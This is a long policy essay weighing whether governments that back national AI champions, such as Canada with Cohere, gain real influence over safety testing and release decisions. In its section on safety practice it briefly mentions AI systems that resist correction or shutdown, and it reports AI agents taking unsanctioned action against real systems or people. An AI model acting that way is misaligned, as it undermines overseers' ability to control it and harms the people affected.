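# Do state-backed national AI champions give governments real leverage over AI safety?

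## What national AI champions are and what leverage over safety means

A national champion is a domestic company that a government singles out for money, contracts or favourable rules because it wants the country to have such a firm. Governments have favoured steelmakers, energy companies and computer manufacturers for decades, and several now favour AI companies too. In October 2026 Canada committed to buying shares in Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models. The United Kingdom runs a £500 million venture fund for AI companies, and US officials have discussed holding shares in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Governments give mostly economic reasons for this support, which may or may not also give them a say in how AI companies test, release and secure their systems.

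### Champions, state companies, public models and suppliers

*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) uses "champion" both for AI laboratories that a government picks for financial and regulatory support and for those that merely benefit from a general wish to see them grow. Almost any promising start-up would meet the wider definition, so it is better to count only companies that someone in government has chosen. Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, publicly made such a choice about a year before the government bought shares in Cohere, saying, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion" (quoted in BetaKit, *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, 2026).

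Governments can favour a firm by means other than money. The OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009), the record of a meeting of competition officials, also covers governments that encourage domestic mergers or oppose a foreign takeover. Britain combined subsidy with merger in 1968, when it oversaw the creation of the computer maker ICL from several domestic firms.

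A champion usually remains a private company rather than a state-owned one. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) classes a company as state-owned if the state controls it, either by holding most of the voting rights or through equivalent influence, such as the power to appoint most of the board or the chief executive. A minority stake can be enough if a shareholders' agreement gives the state effective control. A golden share, which lets a government veto named decisions such as a sale or a move abroad however small its holding, can also be enough if the vetoes are broad enough. Control matters for safety because a government that has it can replace managers who insist on a hasty release, while a government with a tenth of the shares has to persuade them or find something to threaten them with.

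Switzerland took another route with Apertus, a language model from public institutions. Researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich, the country's two federal technical universities, built it with the national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, released the trained model along with its training code, data-preparation scripts and intermediate versions. Nobody in Bern needed leverage over a company here, because public bodies took the release decision themselves. They still had to take one: the team ran safety tests on the first version and published it with a warning that anyone deploying it should test it further. After a year Apertus had passed four million downloads, though weaknesses on key tasks limited its competitiveness, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

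A company can sell to the state without being a national champion. Abu Dhabi's state cloud, which provides computing to government and regulated industries, involves both a champion and an ordinary supplier. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from a Washington think tank, lists the American company Oracle as the operator and the local firm G42, with its cloud arm Core42, as the provider of the underlying infrastructure. The emirate could in principle replace Oracle with another vendor, but it has reasons to want G42 based at home. A government can also put pressure on an ordinary supplier by threatening to buy elsewhere, which doesn't require owning anything.

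### Sovereign AI and who backs whom

National AI champions are one tool of a wider policy called sovereign AI, in which governments back AI computing, models or data to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. CNAS counts a project as sovereign AI only if the state explicitly ties it to national strategic interests and invests substantial public money in it. By June 2026 it had found 184 such projects. About 59 per cent concerned infrastructure, mostly compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), 32 per cent concerned models and 9 per cent data. Frazier distinguishes strong sovereignty, in which every input is domestic, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies control part of the supply. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the term partial sovereignty because real countries always mix domestic and foreign parts. Most projects do rely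 on American technology somewhere.

According to CNAS, governments back national AI champions for security, economic growth, culture and autonomy, while CSET lists national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power. Neither list includes stopping a developer from releasing a dangerous model. State funding could still give governments influence over safety, but that influence would probably be a by-product of spending they justified on other grounds.

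| Government | Company or companies | Form of backing |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Cohere | Purchase of shares |
| France | Mistral AI | Public investment and political promotion |
| United Kingdom | Start-ups in the portfolio of its AI venture fund | Venture capital |
| South Korea | SK Telecom's consortium and other teams in the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project | Research grants |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 and Core42 | A role in Abu Dhabi's state cloud |
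| Saudi Arabia | Humain | Founding by the state's Public Investment Fund |

Humain shows that the categories overlap, since a government can create and control a firm and still treat it as a champion.

### Safety practice and one release decision

Safety practice is what a developer does to prevent serious harm: testing a model before release, protecting it from theft, building safeguards against misuse, reporting incidents, and deciding when to delay or withhold a model. Some developers publish part of this in a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the harms: real help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and systems that resist correction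 or shutdown. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, recorded nineteen cases across ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

Official language can blur the difference between data security and AI safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) mostly uses "secure" to describe systems that let customers control where their data is stored and who can access it. A model that meets this standard could still help a user write malware.

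Most of safety practice comes together in the decision whether to release a new model before testing is finished. Suppose a company has a model ready and has already given customers a release date. Outside testers, such as the national AI security institute, have had the model for two weeks and need three more to find out whether it gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack. A rival is about to launch, and the company wants to go ahead. If it plans an open-weight release, which lets anyone download and run the trained model, the decision is close to irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. SK Telecom's consortium released its state-funded Korean model this way, under a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute it.

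Leverage is a government's ability to make a firm change its safety practices when the firm would not have done so by itself. If a company would have delayed a release for safety testing anyway, the delay is not evidence of leverage. But a company may also delay a release because it expects a minister to object, so a government can have leverage without any open confrontation. A record of such confrontations is therefore not enough to determine how much leverage a government has.

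### Five conditions for leverage

A government has leverage that counts for safety if five things hold:

1. It knows what is happening inside the firm.
2. It has a right or sanction that it can use.
3. It is willing to use it.
4. Its ability to act lasts after it has spent the money.
5. The firm matters to the risk in question.

In the release case, knowledge means that officials learn before the launch date that the testers have not finished. They will not find this in company accounts, but they might hear it from a government-appointed director, through a contractual right to information, or from the testers. The information also has to reach the officials who can use it, since an institute may do the testing while a different ministry manages the shares. Governments seem to have made the most progress on monitoring. Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen countries and the European Union,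 all AI middle powers, which have influence over AI but no frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability). These governments are building capacity to observe models, but almost none of their evaluation bodies has the power to act on what it finds.

To stop or delay a model release, a government needs a right or sanction that applies to that decision. Investors may hold control rights, which are legal powers attached to the investment, such as votes, board seats, vetoes and access to information. Many of these would not stop a release. Shareholder votes are too infrequent, and a veto over a foreign sale does not cover a launch at home. A government that invests in stages, with each payment depending on agreed conditions, can withhold money over unfinished tests only if the conditions cover testing. Canada will pay Cohere in stages, and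 the company has promised to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but it is unclear whether launching a model with tests unfinished would break that promise. A government can also have legal power over a company without owning shares in it. But Schwab and colleagues found only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in binding law, and no binding duty outside the EU for a developer to have its model evaluated.

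Ownership may make a government less willing to use its leverage. A three-week delay can cost a state shareholder money and embarrass the minister who chose the firm. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said of the purchase, "It is in all our interests for Cohere to succeed." An investor would naturally say that, and a company could fairly read it as a sign that Ottawa would hesitate to hurt it. But a government also has a reason to act, since a scandal at a champion it picked would reflect badly on it too.

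Leverage can also fade over time. A government might get its way over one release because it has yet to make a large payment. Two years later, when the company has a stronger model, the government may have paid the last instalment and have nothing left to withhold. Shares last longer than payments, but only the rights attached to them help. After a sale or the departure of key researchers, the government may hold rights over a firm that no longer makes the decisions that matter.

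Finally, the firm's models have to make a difference to the risk. Schwab and colleagues adopt the threshold in California law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Outside estimates of training compute put both Cohere and Mistral below it at the end of July 2026. If a company's model is weaker than others already on sale, an attacker can use one of those instead, so a three-week delay removes little danger. This is a limited reason to doubt the middle powers' champions, because training compute is a rough guide to danger and Carney's government expects its money to let Cohere develop far more advanced models. Some harms also don't require a frontier model. For example, whether a system of any size can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning.

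### Four conditions met, and no leverage

Suppose a government still owes its champion $200 million, to be paid in instalments over the next two years. The contract lets the ministry cancel the remaining payments if the company releases a model before testing ends. The company's model is as capable as any on the market, but the testers have told the ministry that their work is unfinished. Waiting for them to finish will cost the company $20 million in lost sales.

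A company that cares only about money compares that $20 million with $200 million multiplied by the chance that the ministry would cancel, and the two are equal when that chance is 10 per cent. But the minister has presented the company to voters as the country's answer to foreign AI, and cancelling the payments might put it out of business. Its managers put the chance at 5 per cent, an expected loss of $10 million, and release the model on the planned date. The ministry has information, a legal right, time and a firm worth restraining, but the managers have guessed correctly that it lacks the will to punish them.

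By the same arithmetic, the state's leverage shrinks as it pays out the money. With $50 million outstanding, waiting makes financial sense only if the managers think the chance of cancellation is above 40 per cent. Once the balance falls below $20 million, even certain cancellation would cost less than the delay. Real managers also weigh reputation, future contracts and their own fear of causing harm, any of which might lead them to wait. The ministry's clause would then look effective even though it had changed nothing.

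## The case that public investment buys influence over safety

Supporters of public investment can accept the example of the ignored ministry and still think governments should invest. Without the $200 million, the ministry would have had no clause to invoke and perhaps no domestic company to invoke it against. A more determined minister could have won the delay.

The case has four premises: owners learn things that regulators do not, domestic law can reach a company that incorporates and hires at home, governments can attach conditions to funding, and other governments listen to a country that has a capable developer of its own. The plainest official statement of this case is in the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025), which calls for national champions so that Britain profits from AI and "has influence on future AI's values, safety and governance". Most other official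 texts justify the spending as a way to get growth, access to technology or a share of the profits.

### What governments want from their stakes

Britain's follow-up put growth first. Ministers told Parliament that a new team would make sure national champions had "the compute, data and talent they need to succeed". The Sovereign AI Unit then advertised for a managing partner to build champions with equity and "other levers unique to government". Those levers could include safety conditions, but the job was mainly to find and close deals. The resulting fund, Sovereign AI, now puts its size at more than £600 million and pitches itself to founders with the line "Any serious VC can write a cheque. We match their terms".

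The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released on 4 June 2026, makes a longer case for owning shares in technology companies. It cites France, Japan and the United States as precedents and gives three reasons for taking stakes in the best companies: helping them grow, securing the country's AI supply chain and letting Canadians share the dividends. A new C$500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund may buy shares "at times". The Logic, a Canadian business publication, noted that Ottawa had typically offered loan-like financing instead. The government may also draw on its sovereign wealth fund, which BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder* puts at C$25 billion.

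The strategy comes closest to the leverage argument where it lists "the agency to shape how AI is built" among the things Canada gains when champions stay. The government does not explain how owning shares would give it that agency. Its safety plans are in a separate chapter and use other tools: C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, new privacy and online safety laws, and a certification scheme for trustworthy products. The chapter on champions does promise support for research on models "built with safety at their core", and it praises LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safe-by-design AI. But LawZero is a nonprofit to shield its work from market and political pressures, which makes it an odd example of state influence.

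In the transcript *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*, Mark Carney warns that Canada "lacks the leverage to push back". He was referring to foreign companies that might obtain Canadian data, sell products that ignore Canadian values or put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. These concerns do not include the risk that a Canadian developer releases a model before testing is finished.

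### Public control as an alternative to champions

Advocates of publicly controlled AI want more say over developers than a minority shareholder gets, although safety is not their main reason. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers combine their national laboratories and private champions into a Public AI Company, much as European governments pooled their aircraft makers. The proposal aims for AI that serves the public, keeps countries independent and is large enough to compete. It mentions safety in passing, as one reason to prefer a consortium to a single dominant country.

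Tan and colleagues also criticize Canada and Britain's policy of backing private AI champions. In their comparison of ways to obtain advanced AI, they say this policy brings some economic spillovers but "no public accountability", and that a foreign firm may buy the company. They cite AMD's purchase of Silo, a Finnish start-up that had used publicly funded supercomputers.

Their design would divide control over safety. The consortium would share pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Each country's own company would then do the post-training, which shapes how the model behaves, and deploy the result. Developers build many of their safeguards in post-training, so a government could insist on its own safeguards at that stage. But the model's dangerous knowledge would mostly come from pre-training, which no single government would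 control.

Sitaraman and Parek (2025) sort government programmes into four types in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper. A state can contract with private suppliers, fund networks of universities and nonprofits, merge its interests with those of companies through investment funds and state-owned firms, or run its own AI services as a public option. They favour public AI mainly because it can supply goods that markets neglect, add competition and spread the gains more evenly. They also expect it to make officials better regulators, which is the part of their work relevant to safety.

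### Leicht's $500 billion project

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) starts from the risk that countries could lose access to frontier AI. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, wrote the essay in June 2026, just after the US government had used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model, off the market. The government was worried about cybersecurity at home and, in Leicht's account, barely considered its allies. He argues that if frontier AI becomes decisive for economic and military power, and the United States stays this volatile, a country either owns a frontier system or is at the mercy of those who do.

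No middle power could pay for one alone. Leicht would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia and allow Britain, Japan and South Korea to join later. His rough budget is $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to limit public opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing companies' teams and technology | $25 billion |
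| Rented computing until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Governments would own most of the laboratory at first and could later sell part of it. Each would appoint a "czar", a senior politician with a team of technical policy staff, like the British taskforce that became the first AI safety institute. The czars would tell the laboratory when it was crossing a government's firm limits on safety or national security, and tell governments when they were close to impeding progress.

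This gives the owners a channel for safety demands, but Leicht has tried harder to protect the laboratory from politicians than to help them restrain it. He told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that the coalition should "stay out of their hair as much as we possibly can". Members would also commit their money on the first day and could never withdraw it. The rule is meant to stop Washington from getting members to pull out one by one. But it would leave each government with no money to withhold, so any influence over a release would have to come from its vote and its czar.

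Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen. He would rather see allies build data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access to their models, and keep the project as a fallback. Earlier in the year, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) had urged middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their economies. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praised the new essay but worried that it accidentally made a case for doing nothing.

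Others who start from the problem of dependence propose different remedies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) also recommends a joint project, on the ground that no mid-sized economy can match the United States, which controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises against building a rival and suggests that middle powers buy shares in the leading companies once these are listed, in return for guarantees of access. A government that only wants part of the profits may not need shares. According to Reed (2026), who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, Leicht prefers corporate income tax to equity stakes.

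### Owners learn things that regulators do not

A government with a seat on a company's board could see budgets, launch plans and internal arguments about testing while managers can still change their plans, whereas a regulator usually sees what the company has to file, often after the event. A company that hopes for more public money also has a reason to answer questions that the law doesn't require it to answer.

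Sitaraman and Parek also argue that a government that builds and runs AI systems understands them better, writes better contracts and regulates better. Buying everything from outside suppliers has the opposite effect.

Sitaraman and Parek's argument is weaker when the government is a shareholder, because they expect these gains from research networks and public options, where public bodies do the technical work. An official doesn't learn how to train a model by reading Cohere's board papers. Sitaraman and Parek placed Canada among the countries that rely on research networks. Since the equity plan, Canada has moved a step towards their third type, in which state and corporate interests merge. They warn that companies in such a system may capture the officials meant to oversee them.

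Directors also owe the company duties, including confidentiality, that may prevent them from passing what they hear to a ministry. And a safety institute with access to the model may learn more about its dangers than any director. To support the premise, a government would have to learn something about safety through its stake that its testers and regulators didn't know, and learn it before a release.

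### Domestic law can reach a company at home

Governments can inspect offices, summon executives and fine companies far more easily within their own territory. On this view, public investment matters because it keeps companies there. The Canadian strategy reports that nearly 70 per cent of Canadian-led start-ups end up with headquarters abroad, and the growth fund is supposed to keep more of them "anchored in Canada". Carney made the legal point that a domestic language model lets Canadians' data stay in the country under Canadian laws and standards.

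He was talking about data, though, and those laws exist for data. A critic would first ask which law the government means to enforce on testing, since Schwab and colleagues found no binding evaluation duty outside the EU. Keeping Cohere in Toronto has some value because it preserves Canada's ability to impose such a duty later, but until then Canada has no such duty to enforce.

A government also does not have to own a company to have leverage over it. A commenter on Forethought's article pointed out that Google DeepMind is still registered in the UK, so Britain could take it over in an extreme case. A government can also regulate products sold in its market wherever their maker is based. The claim that public investment buys influence over safety would gain support if a company that would otherwise have left stayed because of public money, and then changed how it tested or released a model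 because of a domestic law that could not have reached it abroad.

### Money can carry conditions

A government could use a funding contract to ask a company for things that no statute requires, such as early access for the safety institute, prompt incident reports, or a minimum standard of security for its models. This could be faster than legislation, which can take years to pass, because a contract needs only the agreement of both parties. Tan and colleagues describe a similar bargain with public utilities, which get privileged access to markets in return for serving everyone, and suggest that AI companies could receive public data and compute on similar terms. They also want their own consortium to have milestones and a planned shutdown if it fails, although they would judge failure by whether it can "scale or deliver" rather than by safety.

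Companies can refuse the money, so if a private investor offers the same sum without a testing clause, the government has to offer something extra. Sovereign AI offers founders £1 million to £10 million on venture investors' terms, plus up to a million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip). Tan and colleagues price 100,000 GPU-hours at about $150,000, which would make the full allocation worth around $1.5 million, though prices vary with the chip. A first government contract may be worth more to a young company than the compute. But if a condition cost a start-up much more than these extras were worth, it would probably go to another investor.

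A government that also wants the company to keep its headquarters, jobs and patents in the country may use up its bargaining power on those demands before it raises safety testing. Canada's plan to be an "anchor customer" might serve safety better than its shares, because a customer can renegotiate its terms each time a contract comes up for renewal. That influence would come from buying the product, however, rather than from owning part of the company.

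Contracts are the easiest evidence to check. The claim that public investment buys influence over safety requires agreements that state the company's safety duties and what happens if it breaks them. Preferably, there would also be a case in which a government withheld money or a company delayed a model because of such an agreement.

### A country with a capable developer gets a hearing

Supporters expect public investment to increase a government's influence most abroad. A country that only buys AI can ask foreign developers to be careful, but one with a strong developer also has technical staff who know what is feasible, something to trade and a credible alternative if talks fail. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026, which, according to the Canadian strategy, will produce shared infrastructure and standards for evaluating AI. Forethought hopes that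 stronger middle powers could press the United States and China to slow reckless development. Few other sources in this literature explicitly link national strength to safety at the frontier.

Forethought, however, would have middle powers draw their strength from data centres, diplomacy and the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, rather than from owning a developer. Even Leicht's project would depend on chipmaking equipment, since the coalition would have to threaten to restrict exports of it to stop Washington from cutting off the coalition's chip supply.

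The developers that governments now back may also be too weak to be taken seriously. The Canadian strategy describes Canada as home to "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world", but outside estimates put Cohere below the usual frontier threshold. Leicht calls Cohere and Mistral an "insufficient model" for his project and thinks a company that stays a few months behind the leaders solves the wrong problem. Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* (2026) likewise doubts that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each will change much.

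A test of this premise would require a negotiation in which a country with its own AI developer won a commitment on testing or security that a similar country without one could not get. Britain's case will be hard to interpret because it has DeepMind, a respected safety institute and diplomatic weight all at once. A government with a champion to promote may also use its influence to seek chips and export markets rather than safety commitments.

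## The case that champions weaken safety policy or add nothing to it

Critics of national champions make two arguments. The first is that backing a company makes a government worse at controlling AI, because officials then have a reason to protect the company and because another competitor speeds up the AI race. The second is that backing a company makes no difference to safety, because the most dangerous models come from American and Chinese companies that the government does not own.

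The claims that champions weaken safety policy and that they add nothing to it are hard to fully reconcile. If Cohere is too weak to affect frontier AI development, it is also too weak to speed up the race there. But a government trying to spare even a weak company can reduce safety at home if it relaxes the rules for every developer that sells in the country.

### A government that profits from weaker rules

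In June 2026 US senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take half the shares of the leading AI companies, with votes and equal representation on their boards, so that it could block harmful decisions. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share his goals but think shares are a poor way to reach them. They argue that a state that owns shares gains when the price rises, so it has a reason to remove regulations, hold back competitors and push AI into uses that don't suit it. In their example, a public fund holds shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. If Nvidia doubled in value, so would the holding, and the fund's managers would support chip sales as keenly as any private investor.

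The same reasoning applies to a delayed release. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, and a rule that delays a release until testing is finished lowers its value by 2 per cent. A government with 5 per cent of the shares loses $1 billion on paper, and one with 50 per cent loses $10 billion. The senator's plan would give the government real power to block the release, but using that power would cost it ten times as much as with the smaller stake.

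However, governments already share in company profits through tax. US federal corporate tax takes 21 per cent, and a 5 per cent stake would add only about four percentage points. If money alone made regulators lenient, tax should already have done so. Sanders and Schneier also want taxes, such as a levy on data centres' energy use, and the treasury would gain from more data centres under that levy. Shares still carry a greater risk of favouritism because they tie the government to one company rather than a whole industry. Their price can also fall on the day a minister announces a rule, while any loss of tax comes later and is hard to trace.

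Sanders and Schneier's main example is Norway. They argue that its sovereign wealth fund has not made the oil companies it invests in any greener, and that the government's dependence on those companies has held back climate policy. But Norway created the fund to invest its oil income, and the country would depend on that income even if the fund held no oil shares. Their other example, American public employees' pension funds, is closer to a government buying a stake in an AI company. These funds own shares in many companies, but their legal duty to earn a return takes priority over using the shares for the public good.

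Supporters of public ownership reply that it gives citizens more control. Todd Tucker, who writes on economic policy, defended the senator's plan on this ground in an exchange that appears in *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog. The blogger, who opposes public equity, asked whether the argument applied only to the US government. If it does, it is of little use to Canada or Britain, which could hardly make OpenAI hand over half its shares.

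Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a state cannot credibly act as shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority without clear barriers between those roles. Kalash, a fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, would put the shares in a separate public fund with limited votes or none, and keep officials off the board. Independent regulators would enforce safety rules set by general laws. This would probably reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also remove the influence that supporters of public ownership want, because a government that cannot vote its shares cannot use them to delay a release. Kalash would instead secure safety testing in return for public compute, energy or contracts, which a government could do without owning any shares.

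Ownership can also lead officials to promote a company's products. In 2025 the US government became the largest shareholder in Intel, a struggling chipmaker, with a stake of about 10 per cent. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then called technology executives, including Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips, according to a press report that Sebastian Mallaby describes in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Lutnick did not relax a safety rule, but a minister who has promoted a company to its customers will find it awkward to announce that its product failed a test.

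France promoted Mistral in a similar way. Earlier AI summits in Britain and South Korea had concentrated on safety and shared rules. Frazier recounts that French officials used much of the Paris summit in February 2025 to show off Mistral and attract capital, and President Emmanuel Macron promised investors that he would "simplify" EU regulations. He might have made that promise even without a national champion, since he also wanted foreign money for data centres.

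### Why a company might want the state as a shareholder

In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reported to be suggesting that leading AI companies each give the US government 5 per cent of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). His stated reason was that Americans should share in the profits. OpenAI's 5 per cent would be worth $50 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion, which the company might reach when it goes public.

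Giving the state shares might still be a good deal for an AI company if it buys what Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, calls "insurance against regulation". Zuckerman also doubts that a state can regulate an industry in which it has invested. Sanders and Schneier think the owners of AI companies expect to get back more in favourable policy than they give up in shares. Kalash adds that a small stake may cost a company less than antitrust action or a forced break-up.

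These are guesses about motives, and Mallaby has a different one. He thinks OpenAI is short of money and wants to show investors, before it goes public, that the government supports it and will help it win contracts. On either account the company hopes for special treatment, but only Zuckerman's concerns safety rules. A company cannot be sure that the shares will protect it, because giving them to one administration doesn't bind the next. The June order that forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market is the kind of decision a company would want to insure against. A government with shares in Anthropic might have hesitated, or it might have acted anyway because it feared cyberattacks more than a fall in the share price.

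Companies can get much of this protection from regulation without giving up any shares. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of an arms race with China has won American AI companies public support and insulated them from regulation by making calls for accountability seem harmful to the nation. Opponents of regulation used the arms-race argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. People from the industry have also taken government posts. Michael Kratsios, for example, moved from Scale AI, which prepares training data, to run the White House science office.

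AI Now's account also gives reason to doubt that conditions attached to public support will last. The Biden administration attached a few conditions to its support for the industry, and the Trump administration dropped them when it repealed Biden's executive order on AI. A signed contract would be harder to undo than an executive order, but a later government could still decline to enforce it.

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, whose leading companies can plausibly claim that national power depends on them. A smaller champion can instead threaten to leave. OpenAI has made that threat, according to AI Now, but it would be more believable from a company in Toronto because many Canadian start-ups already move abroad.

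### One more competitor

Frazier worries more about many governments backing their own developers at once. When one country does so for fear of depending on others, the rest have more reason to follow, and international cooperation shrinks. Governments would then find it harder to agree on safety rules that each might accept if the others did.

Another capable developer could also leave defenders less time to prepare, as Leicht described in his interview with 80,000 Hours. If a middle power's company stayed four months behind the leaders and published its models for anyone to download, any dangerous ability the leaders discovered would reach everyone, including terrorists, four months later. If a new model could find flaws in hospital software, hospitals would have four months to repair them, even if the repairs needed longer.

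Chinese developers already release open-weight models that trail the frontier, so a new follower would make such capabilities available sooner only if it trailed by less. Neither Cohere nor Mistral has come close to that. The argument is therefore stronger against Leicht's proposed $500 billion laboratory than against existing champions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sees a third frontier project as beneficial because it thinks leaving the field to two countries is dangerous. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht calls the fear of adding another party to the race a bad reason to oppose European AI development, though he thinks there are sound economic reasons to oppose it.

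### Middle powers and the frontier

Leicht mainly argues in his January essay that middle powers cannot steer American and Chinese developers, and that people who work on catastrophic AI risk should stop trying to use middle powers to do so. He expects a frontier developer to get Washington to push back whenever an EU rule becomes a real burden, and he thinks the United Nations has no power over an issue when a major power objects. Rules from abroad worked best while AI was obscure enough for mid-level officials to settle the details, but heads of government now pay attention.

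He also thinks the attempt backfires. It lets American opponents dismiss safety rules as "European-style", and at home it makes advocates seem willing to use up their own country's influence on a global cause. He thinks advocates should work instead on deployment and resilience, meaning how a country uses AI and how well it withstands misuse. Criminals will target rich populations whose governments have prepared poorly, so these countries need better defences. They also need a plan for when income moves from their workers to American AI companies.

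The essay is not mainly about champions, and Leicht criticises safety advocates for being slow to support European computing and model development. Concluding that champions are irrelevant takes a further step. If Canada cannot use law or treaty to change what OpenAI tests, owning part of Cohere won't change it either. A domestic company could still help with deployment, for example by supplying hospitals with a model that local officials can inspect, but a government can demand that as a customer.

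Leicht and Ball give middle powers similar advice in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Such countries "do not control whether and how AI gets built", they write, and should not wait for "a sovereign solution that never arrives". Their summary ends with four questions for governments: how to guarantee access to imported AI, how to reform the public sector, which economic bottlenecks to occupy and how to redistribute income. None is about making a developer test its models more carefully. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht leaves some room for domestic models less capable than the frontier, alongside several import deals.

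*Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), also puts access ahead of ownership. In the foreword, Blair tells leaders to "resist the urge to own every model and data centre". The United States and China control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and the paper suggests that other countries build small models for local needs, adopt AI widely and train officials who can evaluate it. Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. That total is over a thousand times the size of Canada's new growth fund.

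The Institute published its advice five months before Washington forced Fable 5 off the market. That order exposed a weakness in any plan that relies on access to American models. Leicht does not think the order refutes his preferred deals, since they promise allies the same access as American customers, who also lost Fable 5. A domestic champion might have given Canadian offices a substitute in the meantime, but it would not have made Fable 5 any safer.

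### How middle powers might act together

The most ambitious answer to Leicht's argument was proposed before he wrote his essay. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, sets out a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them. Penalties would rise in agreed steps to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. All members would act at the same time to spread any retaliation between them.

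The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The countries Leicht lists for a joint laboratory would easily meet the first threshold. But they have less than a tenth of the world's population, so the coalition would need India or several other populous countries.

Leicht praises the paper's honesty about what it would take to stop the superpowers, but considers the plan an "impossible sell". Each government could gain by defecting, and none could back out safely. The two organisations concede that economic isolation might not deter a superpower that believed it was close to superintelligence. Even so, ControlAI's founder repeated the call for a ban in June, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026).

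Even if the treaty could work, it would not need champions, because its members would bargain with trade and technology exports. The two organisations also accept that no middle power can compete at the frontier. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives middle powers a smaller role. The United States and China would run it at first, and other states might join the governing council if they had significant power or specific leverage over AI development.

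guywj proposes that allies pool their control over scarce parts of the AI supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan makes other chipmaking equipment. guywj admits that ASML alone has brought Europe almost no leverage, because Washington can retaliate in trade, finance and security. A coalition could withstand more pressure, and if it fell apart, it would have cost far less than Leicht's laboratory. But guywj wants the coalition to bargain for access to American models rather than for safer ones.

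Forethought's proposal bears more directly on safety. It advises middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, then use it to ensure that a future superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. They would be demanding that a developer train its model in a certain way, and they would need skilled testers with access to the system to check that the developer had complied.

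Leicht writes in the January essay that middle powers might affect AI development again if they reached a "position of strength" by pursuing their national interests. Supporters of champions could say that Canada is doing exactly this with Cohere. Leicht's later essay on the laboratory rules out that reading, because he thinks anything short of the frontier would not give a country the strength it needs. In his interview, he said he would back the joint project if the United States blocked access deals or restricted chip exports to allies, and if governments found the political will. He expected a six-month delay to add at least $100 billion to the project's cost.

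### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute is about whether governments can and do obtain safety rights when they invest. Critics expect governments to accept the same terms as any other investor.

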